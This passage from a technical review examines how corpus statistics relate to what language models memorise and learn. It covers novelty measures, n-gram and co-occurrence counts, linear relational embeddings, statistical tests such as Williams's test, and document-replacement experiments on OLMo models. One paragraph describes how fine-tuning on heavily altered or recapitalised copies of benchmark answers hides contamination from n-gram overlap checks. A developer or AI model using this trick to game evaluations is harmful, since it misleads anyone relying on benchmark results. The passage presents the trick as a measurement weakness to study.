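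A novelty figure needs to be compared with human writing, because people repeat phrases too. Merrill and colleagues used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people had written after the Pile was finished. They avoided the Pile's own validation documents because a quarter of those shared a string of at least 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% matched it exactly for their first 1,000 tokens.

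| Length of string | New in text from the largest Pythia model | New in later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model repeats long strings more often than people do. In its text, 93% of ten-token strings are new, compared with 98% in human text, so its share of familiar strings is about three and a half times as high. The model also produces slightly more new pairs of tokens than people do, but this isn't evidence of creativity, because nonsense is usually new too, and Merrill and colleagues note that they didn't control for quality.

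Larger models wrote less novel text, but the method of choosing tokens mattered even more. The figures above come from sampling, in which a token with a probability of 10% is chosen 10% of the time. When the largest model always chose the most probable token, only 69% of its ten-token strings were new. The network and its training were the same in each case, so novelty depends on how tokens are chosen as well as on the model. A study that reports a novelty figure without giving the method is therefore incomplete.

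Merrill and colleagues also examined the model's probabilities on the set-aside documents. For strings longer than ten tokens, the model's loss on the final token (how badly it predicted that token) was about half as large when the whole string had occurred in training as when only the part before that token had. More frequent strings had lower losses. Some of this would probably happen anyway, because strings that recur tend to be predictable for anyone who knows the language.

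### Why a count of zero is weak evidence of generalisation

It is tempting to conclude that a model generalised whenever it writes something that the corpus doesn't contain. But almost everything is missing from the corpus. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token strings is

$$50{,}000^5\approx 3\times10^{23}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a corpus of 2 × 10¹² tokens could contain all 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, but not every string of three. It has at most 2 × 10¹² places where a five-token string can start, so it contains at most one in about 150 billion of the possible five-token strings. Even if only one in a million of these made sense, there would still be more than 150,000 times as many sensible strings as the corpus could hold.

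A program can therefore write new strings without learning much. Suppose it chooses each word at random from those that followed the previous word somewhere in the corpus. Every pair of words it writes is in the corpus, but nearly every ten-word string is new. It would probably score higher on this measure than both Pythia and the people on Reddit, even though it doesn't generalise in any interesting sense.

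A count of zero rules out an exact copy, but not a near-copy, if the researcher searched all of the training text with the right tokenizer. A changed comma, a different line break, a corrected spelling or an updated year in a copyright notice is enough to break a 50-token match.

### Completing text after its removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then took the opening 50-token string of every training document, gave the model the first 25 tokens, and recorded whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for about 152,000 strings.

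The researchers deleted every exact copy of those strings from the corpus and trained a new model on what was left. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them, although each had an exact count of zero in its training text. Someone who tested only the new model and searched its corpus would have found tens of thousands of long strings that it produced word for word without having processed them, which looks like remarkable generalisation.

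Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for text similar to a random sample of these strings and found near-copies of every one, which exact matching had missed. Stricter filters led to fewer completions. When they deleted every 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a target string, the new model completed only about 1% of the targets. A larger share of these completions were patterns that a model could work out, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no completions that went beyond imitating similar text or continuing an obvious pattern, though they tested no model larger than 2.8 billion parameters.

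No single match length suits every purpose. A search for 50-token matches misses near-copies, while a search for five-token matches counts any document that shares a stock phrase with the target as a source. A researcher who wants to claim that a string was not in the training text should report results for several match lengths, and preferably also from a search for near-copies.

In a second experiment, they showed that someone could deliberately exploit the gap. They took short recent texts that the models could not have seen, made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, and fine-tuned existing models on the copies. Even when they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy, at random positions, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write out the original, presumably because each copy contained pieces that the others lacked. Randomly changing the capitalisation also worked in many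 cases. A tokenizer splits "THIS Is A stRing" into quite different tokens from "This is a string", so a search by tokens finds no match. A dishonest developer could train a model on benchmark answers in this way and truthfully report no n-gram overlap.

### Phrases from the question and the answer

Exact strings are of little use for questions with short answers. An answer such as "Florence" occurs many times in the corpus, but a full quiz question with its answer probably never does. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, therefore counted pairs of phrases, one from the question and one from the answer. In translation, the pair might be a phrase and its equivalent in the other language. They used an embedding model to select pairs with related meanings, then counted how often both phrases appear in the same document of the Pile. Dividing this count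 by the question phrase's count gives the conditional probability of the answer phrase. They then calculated the rank correlation between this probability and the one the Pythia models assigned to the answer phrase. They called a high correlation "distributional memorisation" and treated a low one as generalisation. The correlations in the table are for three-token phrases, except on TriviaQA, where the answer phrase was always the whole answer.

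| Task | Correlation between counts and the models' probabilities | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| MMLU (exam questions), mainly knowledge | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| MMLU, mainly reasoning | Weaker than for knowledge | Falls |
| Translation into English and other languages | Not significant for any phrase length | The models write more pairs that the Pile lacks |

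The pairs predicted the models' probabilities at least as well as infini-gram on both sets of questions, which suggests that the link between a question and its answer usually extends beyond a single unbroken string. The TriviaQA result also agrees with the co-occurrence counts of Kandpal and colleagues.

In translation, the result depends on which outcome a researcher measures. The models' translation scores were higher for languages with more phrase pairs in the Pile. But within the task, a phrase pair's count was not significantly related to the probability that a model gave that pair. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn a general skill from more text in a language, then apply it to phrases regardless of their individual counts. With only six languages, the link between scores and counts could also have other causes, such as how closely each language resembles English.

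A low correlation isn't enough to justify the label "generalisation". You would expect one from a model that works answers out, but also from a model that can't do the task, and the Pythia models are weak at MMLU. On one group of questions, the smaller models scored under 10%, where random guessing would get 25%. The correlation would also be low if the embedding model had picked the wrong phrases. This is more likely for a reasoning question, whose answer may share no phrase with anything that helps to solve it.

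Wang and colleagues found that larger models write more new phrase pairs when translating, which seems to contradict Merrill and colleagues' finding that larger models write less novel text. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts, since translation is unlike most of the Pile. The two studies also count different things. A translation can combine two phrases that never appeared in the same training document, even if each phrase appears in the training data.

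To get closer to causal evidence, they estimated how much individual training documents had influenced the models' answers, by comparing the parameter changes that each document and each test question would produce at several checkpoints. On all three tasks, documents with both phrases had more influence than documents with only the answer phrase. Claims based on counting answers can therefore mislead, because a document can contain the answer and still have had little effect on whether the model learned it. The sample was small, at 50 documents per question, and the method approximates the effect of training on a document without retraining the model.

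### Similar text and documents that show a method

If looking for exact answers is too narrow, a researcher could measure how similar the corpus is to a test as a whole. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tried three measures of similarity, based on words, embeddings and a language model's predictions. When given the same task in different languages, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters did better in the languages that were more similar to its mostly English training text. But similarity did not explain which tasks in a standard benchmark collection the model did well on.

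The two results are compatible. Translating a task changes its similarity to the corpus but has little or no effect on its difficulty, whereas different tasks vary in difficulty, format and scoring, which could easily hide an effect of similarity. Kim and colleagues found that word frequencies did track benchmark scores when they kept the benchmark the same and changed the corpus. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) also disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that the right measure of similarity can explain a significant part of the variance in performance. The failure across benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that training text doesn't matter, though it is a good reason not to assume, as is common, that a model does well on a test because the corpus contains plenty of similar text. Counts of answers have the same limitation, since a benchmark whose answers occur often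 in the corpus may still be harder than one whose answers are rare.

Text can also help a model answer a question without resembling the answer. Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced models' answers. For reasoning questions, these were documents that show how to carry out a procedure, and they generally did not contain the answer. Like Wang and colleagues' estimates, these estimates of influence don't establish what a model trained without those documents would have done.

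A language model could learn to find the slope of the line through (3, 5) and (7, 13), which is 2, from a page that works out the slope of a different line step by step. Exact n-gram counts would not show whether it had. A search for the question and its answer would probably find nothing, and a researcher might conclude that the model solved the problem without help from its training text. If the researcher searched only for "2", nearly every page of the corpus would match, which might suggest that the model had seen the answer often enough to guess it. The relevant number is how many documents explain how to find a slope, in any words and with any figures. To count them, a person or another model has to read the documents and recognise the method, which an exact search cannot do.

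## Comparing several statistics on the same outcome

Term frequency, co-occurrence counts and n-gram counts each correlate with something language models do. A correlation for one count is weak evidence that it is the right statistic, because the counts also correlate with one another. A more demanding test is to calculate several counts for the same facts and compare how well each predicts the same outcome. Merullo and colleagues made this comparison for how models represent facts internally, and *LMEnt* made it for how well models answer questions.

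### Linear relational embeddings

Merullo and colleagues took their outcome measure from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", every layer produces a vector for each token. Let **s** be the vector for the last token of "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and **o** the vector for the last token of the prompt at the final layer. The model calculates the probabilities of the next token from **o**, so **o** should make "trumpet" likely.

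Many layers lie between **s** and **o**, and what they compute is not linear. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a linear function could still approximate it for every musician at once:

$$\mathbf{o}\approx\beta W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$$

The matrix *W*, the vector **b** and the number β stay the same for all subjects in a relation. This function is called a linear relational embedding (LRE). The researchers derived it from the model instead of training it. For each of eight example subjects, they calculated the Jacobian *J*, a table of how much each number in **o** changes when each number in **s** changes slightly. They then averaged over the examples:

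$$W=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}J_i,\qquad \mathbf{b}=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(\mathbf{o}_i-J_i\mathbf{s}_i\right)$$

The averaged Jacobian underestimates how far **o** moves, and β corrects for this.

An LRE gets two scores. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which it predicts the same next token as the full model. Causality is the success rate of the editing test mentioned earlier, which runs the function backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researcher takes the final vector **o′** for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and calculates the change in **s** that should produce it:

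$$\Delta\mathbf{s}=W^{-1}(\mathbf{o}'-\mathbf{o})$$

(In practice, *W*⁻¹ is an approximate inverse.) The researcher adds this change to the vector for Miles Davis, lets the model continue, and checks whether its answer changes to "guitar".

Merullo and colleagues preferred causality to faithfulness because a model at an early checkpoint often outputs the same token for every subject. A function that always returned that token would score perfectly on faithfulness without encoding any facts.

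### Co-occurrence against single-name counts

Merullo and colleagues fitted LREs for 24 factual relations, such as capital cities, company headquarters and the mothers of famous people. They dropped a 25th, the continent a landmark is on, because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. They tested eight checkpoints of the OLMo models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. For each checkpoint, they counted names only in the batches the model had processed by then. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names took 900 processors about a day.

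Co-occurrence was the best predictor of causality, with a correlation of 0.82. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average co-occurrence count passed a threshold of about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training usually had high causality by then, which suggests that repetition matters more than total training time. But relations with high counts may also be easier to encode for other reasons. Merullo and colleagues tested only three models, so they didn't draw conclusions about how the threshold depends on model size.

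These thresholds don't measure how often a model needs to process a fact before it can answer a question about it. Stars and their constellations co-occur about 21 times on average, far below the threshold, yet OLMo-7B's accuracy for them was 84%, compared with a causality score of 44%.

The names of the stars may explain part of this gap. The dataset includes catalogue names such as "rho01 Cnc", an example from *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026). "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for Cancer. A model that has learned the abbreviations could name this star's constellation even if the star's name never appeared next to the word "Cancer" in training, so the co-occurrence count would not include the text it learned from.

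Hernandez and colleagues found a similar gap for chief executives of companies. GPT-J named 69 of them correctly, but no linear method they tried matched its predictions more than 6% of the time. They suggest that a relation with so many possible answers may need a more complicated encoding. In Merullo and colleagues' study, causality sometimes rose before accuracy. At one checkpoint, causality was 65% and accuracy was 42% for the country that a food comes from. By the end of training, the two scores differed by 11 points or less on average. Linear encoding and accuracy therefore usually develop together, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model can answer a question has to measure accuracy.

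### A different ranking in a newer model

Rohweder and colleagues also compared counts with LRE scores, using Olmo 3 7B and 28 relations. The order of the three counts changed.

| Count | Correlation with causality (Merullo and colleagues) | Correlation with faithfulness (Rohweder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject alone | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object alone | 0.59 | 0.57 |

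This isn't a strict replication, because Rohweder and colleagues used faithfulness instead of causality, computed rank correlations, counted by document and examined only the finished model. They also included relations such as the gender that people associate with a first name.

The change of outcome could matter a lot. An LRE can be faithful when a relation has only a few possible answers, even if the subject's vector contains little information about which one is right. Those answers are also likely to be common words, so object frequency might predict faithfulness only because frequent objects tend to belong to relations with few possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues' results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation, since the average number of subjects per answer had a correlation of only 0.36 with faithfulness.

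Both scores also use only the first token of the answer. When prompted for where people went to university, Olmo 3 predicted "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE that also predicts "University" gets full credit, although neither prediction identifies a university. A researcher could easily mistake this for good recall of a fact, and choosing a different corpus statistic would not fix the problem.

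### Testing whether one count beats another

Even if everything else were equal, the higher correlation for object frequency than for co-occurrence in the Olmo 3 results (0.57 against 0.46) could be due to chance. Testing whether each correlation is significantly different from zero doesn't show whether they differ from each other. The two correlations are also dependent, since they share the same relations and faithfulness scores.

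Williams's test allows for this. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the correlations of the two counts with the outcome, *r*₁₂ the correlation between the counts, and *n* the number of relations. Then

$$t=(r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,D+\bar r^{\,2}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$D=1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12},\qquad \bar r=\frac{r_1+r_2}{2}$$

If the object and co-occurrence counts correlated with each other at 0.9, *t* would be about 1.6 for the 28 relations, below the 2.06 needed for significance at the 5% level. So this result gives little reason to prefer object frequency to co-occurrence, but it also does not confirm the clear lead that co-occurrence had in the earlier study.

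That lead also becomes less certain if the 24 relations are the units. If the co-occurrence and subject counts correlated at 0.8, the difference between 0.82 and 0.66 would give a *t* of 2.0, just short of the 2.08 needed for significance. With a correlation of 0.9, *t* would be 3.0 and the difference would be significant. A study that compares counts should report how strongly they correlate with each other.

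The researcher can avoid the formula by using a bootstrap, which involves repeatedly drawing a random sample of relations, with replacement, and calculating the difference between the two correlations each time. If the middle 95% of these differences includes zero, the data don't establish which count is better. Rohweder and colleagues used this method to compare two versions of an internal measure, which correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 and 0.77 in Olmo 3. The middle 95% included zero for all seven models they tested, so they didn't claim either version was better.

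### Averages and single facts

The correlations in both studies compare whole relations, so they may be weak evidence about single facts. The average count for capital cities includes very famous pairs and some that the corpus rarely mentions. If one linear function serves the whole relation, the famous pairs may help the model form it, which may then benefit the rare pairs. A capital that appears with its country only 50 times could therefore pass the editing test, even though that count is far below the threshold.

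The method of averaging also matters. A few very common pairs can dominate an ordinary average, while an average of logarithms gives more weight to the typical fact. In Rohweder and colleagues' data, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the ordinary average and 0.42 with the average of logarithms.

The results for Rohweder and colleagues' internal measure depended heavily on whether they compared relations or individual facts. It measures what the model associates with a subject after the neutral prompt "is known for", which names no relation. Across relations, the measure correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. Within each relation, they compared how highly the measure and the LRE ranked the model's answer for individual subjects. Those correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24.

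Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse, predicting corpus counts from the model. They trained a regression on some relations and tested it on others. Its inputs were LRE scores, the model's accuracy, and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They then tested whether a regression trained on one model's scores worked for another model, which could be useful when a developer releases a model without its training text. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the real count.

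| Model tested | Count to predict | With LRE scores | With accuracy and probability only | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Object | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| GPT-J | Co-occurrence | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| OLMo-7B | Object | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| OLMo-7B | Co-occurrence | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The predictions look better for co-occurrence only because most co-occurrence counts are close to their average. Compared with always guessing the average, using the LRE scores improved predictions for GPT-J by 34 points for objects and 19 for co-occurrences. For OLMo-7B, the gains were 8 points and 1. The scores therefore contain more usable information about object frequency. This is compatible with co-occurrence being the better predictor of causality across relations, because that result is about averages for 24 relations, while the predictions here are of counts for individual names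 and pairs.

Some of the regression's predictions were very poor. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother. It estimated 974,550 for Boötes, which appears 2,817 times.

### Entity counts and page views on PopQA

*LMEnt* compared counts for individual questions. It trained 12 models, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, on English Wikipedia alone, so that everything the models had processed could be counted. It identified entities using the links that Wikipedia's editors had added, along with the entity-linking and pronoun-resolution programs already mentioned, and gave each mention a Wikidata identifier.

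To check the counts, they searched for 1,000 entities and had another language model judge up to 100 of the retrieved passages for each. The more passages they retrieved per entity, the more the search methods differed. Precision stayed at 97% or above for the search by identifier, but fell to 84% for a search for the exact standard name and to 27% for the search with every alias. In each comparison with a string search, the search by identifier also found more correct passages for at least two thirds of the entities.

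They then tested five possible predictors of whether their models could answer questions from PopQA:

- the number of training passages that mention the subject;
- the number that mention the answer;
- the number that mention both;
- page views for the subject;
- page views for the answer.

Accuracy for the largest *LMEnt* model most closely matched the number of passages that mention both. The same was true for three models from other developers, including Pythia and OLMo-2, although their training text extends far beyond Wikipedia.

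The joint count's lead over page views could partly reflect better measurement, because the passage counts come from the training text and page views are only a proxy for it. Its lead over the single-name counts is more informative. All three passage counts use the same tagging, and the joint count is probably the least accurate of them because it needs two correct tags. Its lead despite this fits the hypothesis that a model learns a fact from text connecting its subject and object, but it fits equally well with the hypothesis that the model learns which names appear together.

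The joint count still left a lot unexplained. Between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, the largest model learned 8% of the facts whose names appeared together in only 1 to 10 passages during that period. It also forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000 joint passages. These figures may overstate the number of exceptions. Each period covers less than a fifth of a pass through the corpus, so some of the "rare" facts had more mentions elsewhere, and the model could guess others. A "forgotten" fact may be one where two answers have almost equal probabilities and a small change makes the wrong one more likely.

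A further experiment more cleanly separated how often a subject had appeared with the true answer from how often it had appeared with a false one. The researchers put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", checked whether the model repeated it, and sorted the cases by both counts. The model repeated false answers most often when the true answer had rarely appeared with the subject. It was also less likely to repeat a false answer that had often appeared with the subject. An overall correlation for either count could have hidden this pattern, because famous subjects tend to appear often with both answers.

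### Unequal measurement error

A comparison of this kind shows which statistic, as measured, predicts the outcome best in a particular sample. It doesn't show which statistic would win if the researcher could measure them all perfectly. Random errors in a count weaken its correlation with everything else, an effect called attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{count}}\times\text{reliability}_{\text{outcome}}}$$

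Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not random error. Suppose two statistics both truly correlate with the outcome at 0.8, and the outcome has no measurement error. If their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlations are

$$0.8\sqrt{0.9}=0.76,\qquad 0.8\sqrt{0.5}=0.57$$

The statistic measured more accurately appears to predict the outcome much better, although neither is a better predictor. A larger sample would only make this false difference look more certain. Errors in measuring the outcome matter less here because they weaken both correlations by the same factor.

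Attenuation could explain the results of Merullo and colleagues only if the single-name counts were much less reliable than the co-occurrence counts. For object frequency to have the same true correlation as co-occurrence, the object counts would have to be about half as reliable as the co-occurrence counts, since (0.59/0.82)² is 0.52. The subject counts would have to be 65% as reliable.

Such large differences seem unlikely for averages over whole relations, but some difference is plausible. Most texts that contain "Cancer" are about the disease. Texts that also contain the name of a star are much more likely to be about the constellation, so requiring both names removes many of the errors from the count.

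Errors like this aren't random, so the formula gives only a rough idea of their effect. They are also hard to detect by splitting the corpus in half and comparing the counts, because both halves contain the same ambiguous name. A better check is to compare string counts with carefully tagged counts for a sample of names. If the tagged counts are almost free of error, the squared correlation between the two sets of counts estimates the reliability of the string counts.

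### How a comparison can support a false hypothesis

Repeated checkpoints can make a small study look large. With 24 relations at eight checkpoints, there are 192 points to plot, but the eight points for capital cities involve the same countries and overlapping training text. If 90% of the variation lies between relations and only 10% between checkpoints of the same relation, the 192 points contain about as much information as

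$$\frac{192}{1+(8-1)\times0.9}\approx26$$

independent ones. Treating all 192 as independent in the earlier comparison, with a correlation of 0.8 between the counts, raises *t* from 2.0 to 6.0. A bootstrap that resamples whole relations, keeping all their checkpoints together, avoids this mistake.

Comparing checkpoints also confounds repetition with training time. Between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, the count for every relation grows roughly fiftyfold while the model improves in many other ways. Any count that grows during training will therefore correlate with any ability that improves over the same period. Comparing relations within a single checkpoint removes this problem.

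When a researcher tries many statistics, the best one will often owe part of its lead to chance. Rohweder and colleagues, for example, list correlations for single and joint counts, conditional probabilities in both directions and several variants. A good test of the best statistic is to choose it and fit the regression on some relations, then measure how well it predicts the others. Holding out random facts is a weaker test, because facts about the same relation share answers and much else. Rohweder and colleagues left out one type of subject at a time, such as people or countries, and the correlation of their internal measure with faithfulness stayed between 0.70 and 0.80, so no single type produced the result.

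Researchers often use partial correlation to rule out a rival explanation such as fame. It measures the relationship between a count *x* and an outcome *y* that remains after removing what a third variable *z* predicts about each:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

This works only if the researcher measures *z* well. Suppose the outcome depends only on fame, and that the outcome and co-occurrence each correlate with fame at 0.8. Co-occurrence then correlates with the outcome at 0.64, entirely because of fame, and controlling for fame reduces this to zero, as it should. But if the measure of fame has a reliability of 0.5, its correlations with the outcome and with co-occurrence both fall to 0.57, and the partial correlation between co-occurrence and the outcome is 0.47. Co-occurrence seems to have its own effect because the control removed only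 part of the effect of fame. Page views are a particularly risky control for this reason.

### How a comparison can reject a true hypothesis

Attenuation can make a count that matters look irrelevant, and so can a sample in which that count hardly varies. In a study of countries, every subject is a fairly common name, while the number of times each country appears with its currency may vary enormously. If *u* is the count's standard deviation in the sample divided by its standard deviation among all the facts of interest, the correlation becomes approximately

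$$r_{\text{sample}}=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

A true correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 when the count has half its usual spread in the sample. Choosing only very common and very rare names raises the correlation, as in Mozafari and colleagues' study of page views. Before comparing correlations, a researcher should therefore check that the sample covers a similar part of each count's normal range.

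A ceiling or floor on the outcome can also hide a relationship. Causality can't exceed 1, so among relations that already score above 0.9, further repetition can barely raise the score. *LMEnt*'s models answered at most 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly, which leaves little variation for any count to explain. In that case, as with early checkpoints, the probability of the correct answer is a better outcome to use.

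Partial correlation can also remove a real effect. If the subject and co-occurrence counts in Merullo and colleagues' study correlate at 0.8, controlling for co-occurrence lowers the correlation between subject frequency and causality from 0.66 to 0.01. A subject's fame could still have a large effect on what the model learns, all of it through co-occurrence. Fame may lead people to write more sentences that state facts about the subject, and the model may learn from those sentences. A regression that includes PMI along with the three counts that determine it has a related problem.

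If the two counts correlated at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the same calculation would give subject frequency a partial correlation of 0.37. The conclusion about fame would change even though each count predicted causality as well as before. Merullo and colleagues made no causal claims from their correlations, because testing such claims would have required pretraining models on altered text, which is expensive.

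## Changing the training data to test the chosen statistic

The statistic that correlates best with what a model knows may have no effect on what it learns. Suppose that models learned facts only from encyclopedia entries, and that subjects with long entries also came up often in news stories. A co-occurrence count covering both kinds of text would correlate strongly with what models know, but deleting the news stories would lower the count without changing what they learned. The correlation of 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found between co-occurrence and linear encoding can't rule this out. To test whether the count matters, a researcher has to change it, train a model on the altered text and compare that model with one trained on the original.

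### A correlation with the wrong sign

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with artificial text in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. They generated strings of symbols from probabilistic automata, simple machines that move between states at random and print a symbol at each move. The automaton gives the true probability of every symbol, so the researchers could measure exactly how far a trained model's probabilities were from the true ones.

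One study examined how the number of times a symbol occurs in the training data affects a model's error on that symbol. To measure the correlation, the researchers generated text from many automata and recorded how often the symbol happened to occur. To measure the causal effect, they used a sampling method that forces the symbol to occur an exact number of times.

With the forced counts, more occurrences led to smaller errors. In the correlational version, the error rose until the symbol occurred about 250 times, then fell. The automata that rarely produced the symbol were easier to learn overall, which hid the harm from having few examples. These artificial languages are much simpler than English, so the size of the discrepancy may not carry over to natural text, but the same kind of confounding can occur there.

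### Replacing documents in OLMo 2

Nadkarni and colleagues did a similar experiment on natural text. They avoided the cost of a full pretraining run by altering one short stretch of it:

1. They tested early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on facts from 12 relations, such as capital cities. A fact counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model ranked the right answer top, as long as it stayed top at every later checkpoint they tested.
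2. They picked a checkpoint, took the facts learned there as targets, and searched the text since the previous checkpoint for documents that contain both the subject and the object.
3. They replaced those documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training. Over 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the original.
4. They went back to the previous checkpoint and trained on the altered text with the original settings, for 500 steps with the smaller model and 150 with the larger one.
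5. They ran each version five times, including the version with the original text, because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

Removing the co-occurrences meant replacing 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stage of training. Accuracy on the target facts fell each time but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common object for the relation.

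The researchers then replaced every document that mentions either the subject or the object. These documents made up 17.3% to 43.7% of the text, and replacing them completely suppressed learning of the target facts.

They also tried the opposite, moving documents with both names from the next stretch of training into the current one. The models then correctly answered more, but not all, of the next checkpoint's facts early. In both experiments, accuracy hardly changed on the control items, which were all the facts outside the target group.

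In a further test, the researchers used replacement documents that express the same relation between other names, such as another country and its capital, rather than unrelated documents. The effect was similar, so the models needed text about the particular pair, not just practice with the idea of a capital city.

### What the surviving accuracy means

Nadkarni and colleagues correctly conclude that recent co-occurrences encourage learning but aren't responsible for all of it. This doesn't show that co-occurrence matters only a little, because the altered stretches came after 1,500 to 3,000 steps of training on the original text, which made up between 75% and 95% of everything the models had processed. If a pair of names appeared together at a steady rate, the models had still seen most of its co-occurrences. A model that learned only from co-occurrences could therefore have kept much of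 its accuracy.

The researchers name earlier text and chains of facts across several documents as possible explanations. Kandpal and colleagues avoided the problem of earlier text by deleting documents from the whole corpus, but they had to train a model from scratch to do so.

The complete suppression is also hard to interpret, because the larger replacement removed the names as well as the statements that connect them. A model that hasn't processed the word "Peru" for 500 steps may give it a lower probability everywhere. The researchers ranked the candidate answers by their raw probabilities, so the model could get the question wrong even if it associated a Peruvian town with the country as strongly as before. Comparing the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt would help to distinguish a weaker association from a lower overall probability of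 the name.

The control items make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation, but they are not an ideal comparison. They include facts the model had learned long before and facts it had never learned, and a few hundred steps of training probably wouldn't change either. A stricter control would be a random half of the newly learned facts, with their documents left in place.

### Finding documents for exam questions

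Many exam questions have no obvious subject and object to search for. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore used two search methods to find documents relevant to three sets of multiple-choice questions. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, giving more weight to rare words. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) compares embeddings of the texts. The researchers replaced or added about 1,000 documents per question and ran each version three times. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with retraining on the original text.

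| Questions | Model | Removing, BM25 | Removing, DPR | Adding, BM25 | Adding, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | −13.8 | −3.8 | +7.8 | +0.7 |
| MMLU | 7B | −38.0 | −27.7 | +40.1 | +18.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | −18.5 | −10.7 | +7.5 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | −12.7 | −8.0 | +19.6 | +10.4 |
| SciQ | 1B | −41.5 | −30.4 | +26.7 | +13.9 |
| SciQ | 7B | −30.0 | −25.6 | +47.5 | +37.7 |

BM25 had the larger effect in every comparison, probably because DPR was worse at finding the right text. GPT-5 judged fewer of the documents from DPR to be relevant. The result therefore doesn't mean that shared words affect a model more than shared meaning does.

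The researchers selected the questions for the removal experiment because the model had just learned them, so its original accuracy on them was 100% by definition. When they retrained on the original text, accuracy was only 78% to 90%. Without these reruns, they would have attributed 10 to 22 points of ordinary variation between runs to the missing documents. The selection had the opposite effect in the other experiment, where the original accuracy was zero and accuracy in the reruns was 12% to 21%.

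### Holding the other counts fixed

Replacing documents changes several corpus statistics at once. The table shows this for France and Paris in the invented corpus of a million documents. It also lists three changes that would separate the statistics better.

| Change to the corpus | Documents with France | Documents with Paris | Documents with both | PMI (bits) | P(Paris given France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
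| None | 20,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 | 4.32 | 0.30 |
| Replace all documents with both | 14,000 | 9,000 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| Replace all documents with either | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Exchange Paris and Lima in 3,000 pairs of documents | 20,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| Add 20,000 documents with France but not Paris | 40,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| Add 15,000 documents with Paris but not France | 20,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 3.32 | 0.30 |

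For the exchange, a researcher would pair 3,000 documents that mention France and Paris with 3,000 that mention Lima but neither France nor Paris, then swap the city names within each pair. If the paired documents mention their cities equally often, every name keeps its term frequency and document frequency, and the swap changes only which names appear together. In the last two rows, the added documents replace unrelated ones, so the corpus stays the same size.

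The last three changes all lower PMI by exactly one bit, but only the exchange lowers the co-occurrence count. If the model's knowledge of the capital depends on the co-occurrence count, only the exchange should harm it. If it depends on PMI, all three should harm it equally. If it depends on conditional probability, the extra documents about Paris should make no difference.

The exchange makes some documents say that Lima is the capital of France, so the model might do worse because it learned this falsehood rather than because it missed statements of the truth. Comparing the probability of Paris with that of a third city, such as Rome, would partly solve this, since a higher probability for Lima should lower both. The altered text would also keep its mentions of the Eiffel Tower and the Seine, which could link France to Paris indirectly.

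None of these changes separates a stated fact from a mere association. To do that, a researcher could keep both names and edit the relation, for example by changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the largest city in France". The co-occurrence count would stay the same for any unit of text, but the corpus would state the fact less often.

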